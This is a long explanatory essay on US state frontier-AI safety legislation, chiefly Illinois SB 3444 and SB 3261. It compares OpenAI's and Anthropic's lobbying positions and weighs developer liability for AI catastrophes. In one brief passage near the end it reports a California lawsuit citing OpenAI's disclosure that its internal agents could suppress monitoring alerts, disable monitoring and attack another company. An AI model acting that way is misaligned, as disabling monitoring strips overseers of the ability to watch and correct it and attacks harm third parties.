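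Lehane's own precedent suggests that Congress may not follow the states. He told Politico that he had modeled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists secured near-identical laws in many states while Congress debated a federal law and never passed one. That history is good evidence that states will copy one another, but it gives little reason to expect Congress to copy them. State laws may even make a federal law less likely, because companies that can accept the state laws have less reason to press for a federal one. Lehane's reply, in effect, is that the size and influence of the states involved should make a federal bill easier to write and pass. He could add that frontier models raise national security questions that privacy law mostly did not.

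Privacy advocates had another objection to those state laws, which they saw as gifts to the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations. California's SB 53 has a similar limit, since only the attorney general can seek its penalties. Lehane answered that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, and that government oversight would give the public confidence in AI and help reverse the growing opposition to it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that result, which gives it some reason to want rules that people find credible.

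### How reverse federalism differs from the 2025 request

In a March 2025 submission to the Trump administration, OpenAI had instead complained of 781 AI bills in the states and proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government (Lehane 2025). Companies that joined would share what they knew about their models' risks and capabilities. In return they would get "liability protections", including exemption from state rules on frontier model security, with SB 1047 as the example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

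Under that plan, a voluntary program would have displaced state safety laws. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research group, told The Verge Today (2025) that the proposal confused him. Federal law often displaces state law, but OpenAI had offered no national framework to replace the rules it wanted removed. Later that year, when Republicans in Congress proposed their moratorium on state regulation, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI supported "the goal of a strong, national approach" and would take direction from Congress on how to reach it. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, takes the post as a strong hint that the company favored the moratorium, although Lehane stopped short of endorsing it.

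Reverse federalism answers Ball's objection because the state rules come first and are mandatory, and the federal law is supposed to build on them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published on June 2, OpenAI asks Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety only once a "comprehensive federal framework" is in place. OpenAI also rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms, which is hard to reconcile with the protections it had requested fifteen months earlier.

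Forlini calls OpenAI's new strategy a 180-degree change. That fairly describes how the company treats state bills, which it now helps write and often endorses. But OpenAI still wants state laws on frontier safety to end eventually. In 2025 it wanted a voluntary program to replace them, and in 2026 it wants a mandatory federal law, whose strength would depend on what Congress can agree on.

### Why SB 3444 fitted the aim

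Much of SB 3444 looks like an attempt at harmonization. Section 10(b) let a developer qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreement would have left the hardest evaluations to people with the necessary expertise and security clearances. Section 25(b) accepted compliance with another state's substantially similar framework, so a company already following California's rules might not have needed a second compliance program for Illinois. The Act would also have lapsed once federal rules overlapped with it. Niedermeyer gave harmonization as OpenAI's reason for testifying in favor of the bill. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes her as saying that the bill "helped establish a pathway toward harmonization" with emerging national standards.

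The explanation accounts for SB 3444's recognition of federal or out-of-state compliance, but not for the liability protection attached to it. A state can recognize such compliance without changing liability. New York's law lets the state designate a federal rule as equivalent to its own, the Carnegie Endowment notes, and California can do the same for incident reports. Those provisions save developers from filing the same information twice, while SB 3444 would have let developers who used its compliance options avoid paying people harmed by their carelessness.

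The bill also fails the test that Lehane set out in July. It required no incident reports or audits, and it made the safety framework optional. If it had passed, two of the three states would have had mandatory laws and the third would have had a voluntary one with a liability shield, rather than the matching laws OpenAI says it wants.

One explanation is that OpenAI had not yet worked out the doctrine. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, leans toward this view. He is a critic of OpenAI, which subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. He told Politico that everything OpenAI did in the states before Illinois looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", and that its support for SB 315 looked more like "a deliberate reset".

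A less charitable explanation is that OpenAI called for harmonization to get weaker rules. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay by the newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds, had already made this charge against Lehane's August 2025 letter to Newsom, which proposed almost the same routes. The essay calls the letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company would pick the most convenient regulator and use its approval to avoid oversight by the others. The charge has some force because Lehane's proposal did not require a federal agreement to be as strict as state law.

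OpenAI may have started SB 3444 itself. Transformer reports that the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". Cutinello's account of the April hearing uses the same phrase without attributing it to him. If he did say it, OpenAI is less able to claim that it merely supported someone else's bill for its harmonizing parts. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an "iterative process" and that the company would now do all it could to get SB 315 enacted. That is a reasonable explanation for a change of mind, but it leaves unclear who originally wanted the shield.

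### Who chooses the level

A standard shared by three states can be strict or lax, and the most serious objection to reverse federalism is that OpenAI both promotes the shared standard and has a large say in how strict it is. Politico judged that the laws OpenAI favors have "relatively few regulatory teeth" and are more permissive than AI safety advocates would like. Calvin said that OpenAI had worked to weaken both of Wiener's California bills and had then weakened New York's RAISE Act, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law.

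New York is the clearest example, because it aligned with California by weakening its own bill. It dropped the original bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. While Hochul was negotiating the change, some people were already proposing California's SB 53 as the basis for a national standard, according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

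Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had done particularly well with governors, whom he called "incredibly important" because they have the final say on a bill and worry that an overly strict law will lose their states a share of the AI economy. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, objected that the governor's decisions "are not engineered by any one stakeholder" and that nobody had "an outsized seat at this table". Hochul's office did not comment. The outcome in California partly supports Gallegos, since OpenAI got only a narrow version of what Lehane had asked for in his letter to Newsom.

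Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's position is consistent if judged by "who holds the pen", meaning who drafts the laws, rather than by which government it favors. Stan's evidence includes a super PAC, funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that wants federal law to override state AI rules. However, Brockman's donations are his own, and OpenAI distanced itself from the group in May. Lehane also stated the opposite principle in July, writing that critical decisions should be made "by democratic governments, not solely by frontier labs". Legislators did vote for these laws, but that principle could be met even if a company drafted them.

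The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is its support for the audits in SB 315. Calvin had expected the company to push for an Illinois law identical to the other two states' laws, without audits, and was pleasantly surprised. Kudon complained that the audits broke the agreement, as he understood it, that all three states would follow the same framework in the first year. OpenAI endorsed the stricter law even though it would cost the company money and would not exactly match the other two.

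A single choice does not show what OpenAI will do when the next state wants stricter requirements. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the question was whether these laws would become "a springboard" or whether modest standards would "get locked in as the long-term norm". Federal preemption makes his worry more pressing. While the standard consists of state laws, any legislature can raise it, but after preemption only Congress could, and its inaction is what led OpenAI to the states. The June blueprint does call on Congress to treat the state requirements as a foundation and go beyond them.

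Lehane replied to this kind of criticism most directly on September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wrote that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acts, and that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". He endorsed four more California bills that day and said that OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Two of the four concern outside assessors and auditors, so they add detail to an element he had already listed in July. But his tone had changed considerably in eight weeks, from warning states about policy creep to urging them to do more. The two positions are compatible if there is some way to tell a useful addition from creep, and Lehane has so far judged that bill by bill.

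## Anthropic's case for transparency with liability

Lehane's argument for harmonization is about which rules states should share, while Anthropic's objection to SB 3444 concerned what a developer should still owe people harmed by its model after complying with those rules. In April, Fernandez called the bill a get-out-of-jail-free card and told Munis that good transparency legislation must ensure "public safety and accountability". Anthropic believes publishing a safety framework should add to a developer's legal responsibility, not replace any of it. The company also argues that each new law should require more than the last because models keep getting more capable.

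### Why publication should not replace liability

Anthropic gave its fullest reasons for combining transparency with liability in its two 2024 letters about SB 1047. Dempsey wrote in the July letter that private companies do not have adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. A developer that releases a model early keeps the revenue, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Publishing safety frameworks changes this only slightly, because a company with a weak framework risks little more than bad press. If the company may also have to pay for a disaster, it has a reason to find out which precautions work, and the state does not need to know in advance. Dempsey thought this would appeal even to people who doubt that AI will cause catastrophes, since a company that did not believe in a risk could ignore it at its "own peril".

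He also described frameworks as public evidence of what companies consider reasonable care. In the version of the gas attack where the developer ran only a short questionnaire, the families could compare its framework with those of competitors that had promised longer tests. But companies have a reason to write vague frameworks if those frameworks may be used against them in court.

Anthropic presented these light rules as suited to a young field. In August 2024 Amodei told Newsom that more prescriptive rules could make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years, according to Anthropic's second letter. Less than two years later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". The main evidence was that the company's own model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software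 vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic now wanted governments to have the power to block dangerous releases.

Anthropic's detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, is written mainly for the federal government. In it, Anthropic (2026) asks that developers publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months, and that an independent evaluator publicly review whether the report's conclusions are sound. Anthropic opposes federal preemption of state laws unless the federal regime is at least as strong as these requirements. Until then, it wants states to keep "full authority to legislate".

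This is a good reason to expect that a law written for the models of 2025 will need strengthening, but it doesn't help a legislator decide which additions are worth the burden. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei offered a rough test. He wrote that a law should impose only the burdens "absolutely necessary to prevent risk", because illogical rules could discredit the whole effort. Lehane's warning about policy creep is similar.

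### What SB 3261 required

In April, Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which was the forerunner of SB 315. The bill used nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 and put most of its duties on frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have had to write, publish and follow a safety framework called a "public safety and child protection plan". The plan had to describe the company's practices "in detail", whereas SB 3444 called for a high-level summary. A company that redacted part of its plan would have had to explain why and keep the full version for five years.

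Much of this was already law in California. But SB 3261 also set a minimum standard for the plan's contents, which SB 53 does not. Section 15 required a plan that would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if the developer carried it out successfully. It also banned a large developer from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so would pose such a risk. The word "use" would have extended the ban to models that a company ran only internally. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so a court would have had to decide what level of risk was unreasonable.

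SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act contained similar bans on release, and neither ban became law. Anthropic's support for the ban in SB 3261 is surprising, because the bill would have let the state sue over an inadequate framework before any harm occurred, which was the power Dempsey had objected to most in SB 1047. A framework too weak to prevent unreasonable risk would have violated Section 15 on the day it took effect. Anthropic can reply that it had always expected rules to tighten as the field matured, and that SB 3261 created no new agency to write technical standards.

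Section 35 required an annual third-party audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was removed during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

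SB 3261 would have required an auditor to check whether the developer had followed its plan, whether its redactions were reasonable and whether any of its public statements might be false or misleading. The auditor would also have had to list any part of the plan that was too unclear to check, which partly addresses the worry about vague frameworks. But the bill did not require the auditor to judge whether the plan was any good. It also did not require the developer to publish the audit report, although the attorney general could ask to see it. The auditor had to be "reputable", but the bill had no rules on conflicts of interest.

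Two other provisions matched earlier requests from Anthropic. The bill gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, the deadline Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047. From 2028, the attorney general would have reviewed the bill's main definitions every year and had the power to update them, much like the power Anthropic had wanted California to add to SB 53.

SB 3261 also offered some of the harmonization that OpenAI wanted, without a liability shield. The attorney general could have accepted a developer's actual compliance with a federal rule or another state's law in place of a provision of the Act, but only if that rule or law was substantially equivalent or more protective.

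Only the attorney general could have sought penalties, which would have reached $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer. That is very little for these companies. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, or $1 million about every eight minutes, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). The bill did not specify how to count violations, so a long-running breach might have cost more. Even so, a negligence suit by victims' families would have been a much larger threat to a careless developer than anything in SB 3261.

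### Harm to children

Unlike SB 3444, SB 3261 also covered chatbots that children use. Munis reports that under SB 3261 developers "would be held liable" if their model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, but the bill's text as introduced does not support this.

The bill would have created duties for any company with at least $25 million in annual revenue that offered a chatbot in Illinois, if the chatbot had at least a million monthly users and minors were likely to use it. The company would have had to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing risks to children, publish summaries of its assessments when it put a new or substantially changed model into the chatbot, and report any death or bodily injury to a minor within 15 days. The risks covered by the plan included conversations that would count as intentionally or recklessly harming the child if a person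 had been in the chatbot's place.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a 15-year-old to hurt himself, and he does. If the company had published a plan, followed it, told the truth about it and reported the injury on time, it would not have violated SB 3261. If it had skipped an outside assessment promised in its plan, the attorney general could have sought up to $50,000, payable to the state. If the company was also a large frontier developer, the maximum might have been $1 million, because the bill applied that figure to any violation by such a developer. The boy's family could not have sued under the bill and would have received no money from it.

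The family could still have sued for negligence under ordinary tort law and used the skipped assessment as evidence. Unlike SB 53, SB 3261 did not expressly preserve such claims. But it did not exclude them either, and courts do not usually interpret a statute's silence as abolishing an existing right to sue.

The child safety provisions also had a gap. They defined a child safety risk as one from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operated. A company that built a companion app for teenagers on someone else's model would apparently have had to publish a plan, even though its app posed no risks under that definition. Those apps are an obvious place to look for harm to children, so this was probably a drafting mistake.

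### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known objection to Anthropic's policy work is that strict rules help rich companies keep out poorer ones. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and of damaging start-ups through a "state regulatory frenzy". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its regulator, but Sacks means that Anthropic frightens governments into passing rules that only it can easily follow.

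Amodei (2025) replied a week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. According to Kahn, Amodei answered that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

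The exemption is a good answer for start-ups. A company with $20 million in revenue that builds software on Claude would have had almost no duties under SB 3261. The answer is weaker for companies just above the threshold, because a developer with $650 million in revenue would need the same annual audit as Anthropic, which has about a hundred times as much. But the high price of computing power already keeps most companies from training frontier models, as Amodei acknowledges, and an audit would add little to that expense.

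Sacks also warned in August that a regulatory agency would become "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, with models waiting in long queues for approval. The warning does not fit SB 3261, which had no approval process. It is closer to Anthropic's June proposal, under which an agency could stop a developer from releasing further models. However, Anthropic does not propose that every model wait for a license, and it suggests several limits on the agency's power, such as making it go to court or letting it act only on a short list of violations. Sacks has a better point about open models, which anyone can download and run. A power to restrict released models would create special problems for their developers, who cannot easily withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for them.

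Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must follow many rules. The comparison is not very reassuring, because only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models, and losing one competitor would matter far more than losing one restaurant.

Sacks is hardly a disinterested critic. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) points out that he and others on the White House's AI policy team also come from wealthy Silicon Valley interests. Neither his background nor Anthropic's wealth makes their positions wrong.

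Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 also counts against the charge. A company that wanted only to protect its position would have had good reason to support the shield or at least say nothing.

SB 3261 contained one advantage for Anthropic over OpenAI, its largest rival. Anthropic's *Policy* says the company does not offer its consumer product to anyone under 18 and tries to detect and remove younger users. Anthropic could have argued that minors were not likely to use Claude and that the child safety duties therefore did not apply. OpenAI could not have made that argument for long, since it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Some of the burdens Anthropic was willing to impose would therefore have fallen mostly on others. This does not show that Anthropic supported the bill for that reason, and protecting children is a good aim whoever gains from it.

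### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic also makes money from its reputation for caution. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's emphasis on safety has persuaded corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls safety "central to its brand". A law that makes every developer publish its safety tests might therefore give free publicity to Anthropic, which expects to do best on them.

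Such a law could just as easily reduce Anthropic's advantage. If Illinois requires all large developers to publish plans and hire auditors, a corporate buyer has less reason to pay extra for the company that did so voluntarily. Anthropic would also suffer more than most developers from a bad audit.

In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht considers the suspicions about the company's motives somewhat exaggerated. If its staff really believe that AI is dangerous, he argues, they would publish what they know about the risks and expect this to help the case for regulation. He is more worried that Anthropic's roles conflict, because people may discount its warnings about AI when it is also campaigning for controversial laws.

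Anthropic's general reply, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, is that it is making "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. That position is coherent, but it makes commercial success part of the safety plan. Outsiders therefore cannot tell the commercial motive from the safety motive, and have to judge Anthropic's proposals by their contents.

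*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of systematically trying to weaken strong safety laws while seeming to support them. It cites Anthropic's opposition to enforcement before harm, independent agencies, whistleblower protections and mandatory safety frameworks. Anthropic's July 2024 letter supports much of this, although the company proposed narrowing the whistleblower protections rather than abolishing them. The post is wrong about mandatory frameworks. Dempsey wrote that developers "should be required" to establish and publish one, and objected only to the state dictating its contents. The criticism also fits 2024 better than 2026, when Anthropic supported SB 3261's minimum standard for the contents of frameworks.

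### Defending liability without extending it

A more serious problem with describing Anthropic's position as transparency with liability is that in 2026 the company defended existing liability and did not ask for more. SB 3261 would have given victims no new legal claim, and neither did the previous year's state bills. The Carnegie Endowment observed that those bills had all moved away from SB 1047's liability provisions.

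The June framework follows the same pattern. Anthropic writes that compliance with a federal regime should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law, and that Congress should leave existing claims alone. It proposes penalties that rise with a company's global revenue, but a government agency would seek them, and victims would get no new right to sue. Anthropic does ask for safe harbors for developers that share information about threats and defenses with one another and with the government, but these are much narrower than SB 3444's shield. OpenAI had also rejected blanket safe harbors by then, so the two companies no longer differed much on immunity.

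Existing law may not help victims as much as Anthropic's April statement implied. In the gas attack, the developer would argue that the killers were responsible for the deaths, and courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for a crime someone else committed with its product. Under Dempsey's 2024 proposal, if a developer's framework fell short of best practices and this materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would "share liability" even if someone else had partly caused it. Neither SB 3261 nor the June framework has a similar provision.

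The best available defense of the change is Anthropic's August 2024 letter, in which Amodei presented stronger liability as only one of several ways to make companies take their own frameworks seriously. In 2026 the company instead chose independent evaluation, larger fines and a government power to stop dangerous releases. These measures can work before anyone dies, whereas a lawsuit can do so only through deterrence. But they would not compensate the victims' families, and they depend on a regulator that does not yet exist.

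## Should developers be liable for AI catastrophes?

SB 3444 would have taken away a victim's right to sue a careless developer, and Anthropic opposed the bill partly to preserve that right. Nobody knows how much the right would help victims, because no lawsuit over an AI catastrophe has yet reached an American court. But people have begun to sue over smaller crimes in which the attacker consulted a chatbot. OpenAI has raised defenses in those cases that a developer could also raise after a much larger attack.

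### What victims would have to prove today

In the railway station gas attack, the developer skipped a chemical-weapons test that its competitors ran, and 120 people died. To win a negligence suit, the families would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the deaths. The skipped test is good evidence of a breach. It might be enough to prove one even if the whole industry skipped the test, since courts can find a common practice careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for losses in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug companies supplied radios.

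Causation is harder to prove. The developer would say that the killers could have learned the same chemistry in a library, or that even a better test would have missed the danger. The families' best evidence would be the killers' conversations with the model, if the developer had kept them.

The developer would also blame the killers, and courts often don't hold a careless party responsible for harm that someone else caused through a deliberate crime. They make an exception when the conduct was careless because it created a risk of that crime. A landlord who ignores a broken lock may have to compensate a tenant attacked by an intruder, because locks are meant to keep intruders out. Testing whether a model can help make chemical weapons likewise has little purpose except to stop people from making them.

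OpenAI is contesting a similar point in Florida, where a woman has sued it, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT drew up a "personalized plan" for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband.

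The families of the gas attack victims would have a stronger argument that the harm was foreseeable. Their claim would rest on what the developer knew about its own model, or would have learned by testing it, whereas OpenAI's defense concerns what it knew about one user among a great many. A developer whose published safety framework lists chemical weapons as a danger could hardly claim that it had not considered the risk.

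OpenAI fights these suits and also rejects blanket safe harbors. These positions are consistent, since a company can think that courts should hear such claims and that it should win them. But if courts accept its defenses broadly, the victims of a catastrophe that began with a criminal user would recover little, even without a safe harbor.

The company also relies on the First Amendment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the Florida attack has told a federal court that the amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit. This defense is the most far-reaching, because no state legislature could override it. Courts have usually protected the publishers of dangerous information. An exception came in 1997, when a federal appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers.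 But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, a concession an AI developer would not make.

Under product liability, the families might not have to prove carelessness. They would have to show that the model was defective, which in many states means showing that a safer design was practical. A competitor's model that refused the same requests would be good evidence of that. But the doctrine covers only products, and courts developed it for things like cars and drugs. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who fell gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because it thought product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book. Other courts have treated aviation charts as products, since pilots use them more like instruments. A model that explains how to make nerve gas resembles the encyclopedia,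 while one that breaks into a hospital's network by itself looks much more like a faulty machine.

A federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in May 2025, in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies by the mother of a boy who had killed himself. The judge let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so the ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view. Florida's attorney general is now raising the question in a suit against OpenAI, filed in June. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts two product liability claims among the suit's ten and describes them as the most consequential. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports a September ruling that decided only which court should hear the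 case.

Victims of a large cyberattack might get no compensation, because American courts generally do not award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. If a model shut down card payments across Illinois for a week, thousands of shops could lose sales and recover nothing from the developer, even if the developer had been careless.

### The case for limiting liability

A frontier developer sells the same model to many people, so one flaw could do damage in many places at once. This makes the risk very hard to insure. An insurer can price house fires because it has records of many past fires and few houses burn on the same day. It has no record of AI catastrophes, and one of them could bring claims from thousands of its customers at the same time. If nobody will sell enough coverage, a developer could be bankrupted by the verdict over a single mistake.

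The public could lose from this too. Suppose a new model would help hospitals find treatments for rare diseases but carries a tiny risk of disaster. Most of the benefit would go to patients, but the developer would be liable for the whole disaster, so it might hold back a model that the public would be better off having. Congress accepted an argument like this about vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market and threatening the supply.

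A shield would also tell developers in advance what the law expects of them. Nobody has settled how much testing a new model needs, and a jury that has heard from 120 bereaved families may think almost any amount was too little. Legislators do sometimes protect companies that comply with safety rules, but a regulator has usually set those rules, whereas under SB 3444 each developer would have written its own.

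The argument from ruin is sound for very large disasters, but it fits SB 3444 badly because the shield began at 100 deaths. At an illustrative $5 million for each death, the developer in the gas attack would owe $600 million. At Anthropic's August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, a company would take in that much in less than four days. AI companies have heavy costs, but owing $600 million would hardly ruin one of that size. A legislator worried about ruin would cap total damages at a very high figure and let families recover up to it.

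The bill's supporters could also defend it as a reward for disclosure. This argument is stronger than it was in April, because California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attack on another company. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites the company's published research on how models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A cautious company lawyer who read the complaint might well advise publishing less.

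But a legislature can encourage developers to disclose safety problems without excusing their negligence. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because owners might otherwise leave a dangerous staircase unrepaired. A state could treat voluntary safety reports the same way. The families could not use the report itself as evidence against the developer, but they could still sue over the skipped test.

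### How the nuclear and vaccine laws pay victims

Defenders of a shield can point out that Congress has limited liability for other industries, through laws such as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents, and the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Both laws also set up a way to pay victims, but the text of Illinois's SB 3444 contains no fund, no duty to carry insurance and no payment of any kind.

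| | What victims must prove | Who pays them | How the law protects the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | That a major accident caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless | The plant's insurers, then all reactor operators together | A cap on total damages, now about $16 billion |
| Childhood vaccines | That the vaccine caused the injury, which the law presumes for listed injuries | A fund that draws on a tax on each dose | Victims must use the fund first and can bring few claims afterward |
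| SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness, if the developer met the conditions | The developer, if they prove it, and otherwise nobody | No liability for negligence |

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance pools under the nuclear law paid about $71 million for claims and litigation costs, according to PPC Land. Payments under the vaccine law total billions of dollars. Both laws limit compensation. The vaccine law set the payment for a death at $250,000, and victims of a nuclear disaster that cost more than the cap would have to ask Congress for the rest. Still, an injured person gives up part of a claim in return for a quicker and surer payment. Under SB 3444, the families would have given up their negligence claims without getting such a payment in return, only a document published on a website.

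Two other federal laws are closer to SB 3444. A 2005 law bars most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, and it has no fund for victims. Another law from the same year shields makers of emergency medicines and vaccines, including those for Covid-19, from liability except for willful misconduct. It has a compensation fund, but the fund has rejected most applicants. OpenAI would probably rather not cite the gun law in Illinois, though it is a precedent for shielding companies without compensating victims.

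Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, sees another problem with the nuclear comparison. He told Politico that scientists broadly agree on the rules that keep a reactor safe but have no such agreement about AI. PPC Land quotes him as saying that government coverage of the worst AI risks without strict regulation would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". This is a good argument against copying the nuclear law in full, and a stronger one against SB 3444, which included neither strict regulation nor money to cover the risks.

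### The case against the shield

SB 3444 would have removed developers' financial incentive to prevent the largest harms while keeping their incentive to prevent smaller ones. Weil told Munis that the bill required very little of developers in return for "near total protection from liability", and called its approach "pretty indefensible". Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project as saying that there was "no reason" to reduce the liability of existing AI companies.

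Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University and specializes in AI liability, objected to the words "intentionally or recklessly". She told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter when it does something highly dangerous, and that the bill was "setting the bar very low". She was comparing the bill with strict liability, which courts probably would not apply to frontier AI as they do to blasting, partly because they tend to reserve it for uncommon activities and so many people now use chatbots. But her criticism also applies under negligence, since a company can be careless without knowing it.

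Lior added that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had acted intentionally when AI was involved. That is true, but the families could also have overcome the liability shield by proving recklessness, and a written warning that a manager ignored would be evidence of that.

A worse problem with a recklessness test is that it rewards ignorance, because a developer can consciously disregard a risk only if it knows about the risk. A developer that tests its model thoroughly and finds an alarming ability creates evidence against itself, which it could avoid by running only a short questionnaire. Under a negligence test, failing to look for risks can itself be a breach of the developer's duty of care. SB 3444 reduced this problem a little by requiring a developer to follow its own protocol before release, but the developer could write a protocol that required only the questionnaire.

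Some people in Illinois thought that too much liability was the greater danger. One objection was that strict and broad liability could hurt small technology companies disproportionately. Beecher Local's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026) quotes state Representative Daniel Didech's reply that small car manufacturers have to install seat belts just as large ones do, so AI chatbots deserve no special treatment. The objection is reasonable, since a lawsuit that a large company would barely notice can put a small one out of business. But it does not support SB 3444, whose liability shield covered only companies that had trained a frontier model.

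The public also seems to have opposed the shield. In April, Wisor cited a poll in which 90 percent opposed exempting AI companies from liability, but it is weaker evidence than he made it sound. According to Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground*, Impact Research, a firm that mostly polls for Democrats, conducted the survey in February for the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, which both campaign for AI safety laws. Transformer attributes the result to Democrats and independents, so it may leave out Republicans altogether. Neither Wisor nor Transformer gave the exact question or the number of people who answered it. The poll is fair evidence that a plain exemption is unpopular with those voters, but it doesn't show what they would think of a high cap on damages with a fund behind it.

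### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Liability is limited as a deterrent because a company cannot pay more than it has. The threat of a lawsuit therefore stops growing once the damage exceeds the company's assets.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets, and its new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $100 billion. Another $50 million of testing would remove the risk. The public should want the testing, because it avoids an expected loss of $100 million. But a disaster would bankrupt the developer after it lost its $10 billion, so the testing saves the developer an expected $10 million. A developer that cared only about money would skip the testing, even if it were certain to lose in court after a disaster.

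This weakens both companies' arguments. Dempsey's 2024 letter for Anthropic relied on deterrence, which works well for disasters a developer could pay for but badly for the very worst ones. The case for the shield is weaker because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. Its shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the remaining $90 billion, so the victims bear that loss.

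Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, has suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance. PPC Land quotes him saying that this would push insurers to "figure out what the risks are realistically". An insurer that might have to pay $20 billion would want to see a developer's test results before setting a price, and it could charge careful developers less. But insurers also limit how much they will cover, and requiring coverage that nobody sells would amount to a ban. A shared pool like the nuclear industry's would raise the limit, although it would have only a handful of frontier AI companies to draw on, compared with more than 90 reactors in the United States.

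Florida's suit also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and seeks to hold him personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", according to The Next Web. Personal liability might make executives more careful even when their company is worth less than the damage it could do, but it would add almost nothing to the money available for victims.

For the largest disasters, then, a state needs preventive measures, such as audits or the power to stop a release. Liability is a useful addition for smaller disasters, including most of those SB 3444 covered.

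### Bills that would extend liability

While Illinois was considering the shield, legislators elsewhere were moving the other way. Weil has helped legislators in New York and Rhode Island with bills to make AI developers answer for more of the harm they cause, according to Munis. (PPC Land calls him the bills' sponsor, but he is a professor and not a legislator.)

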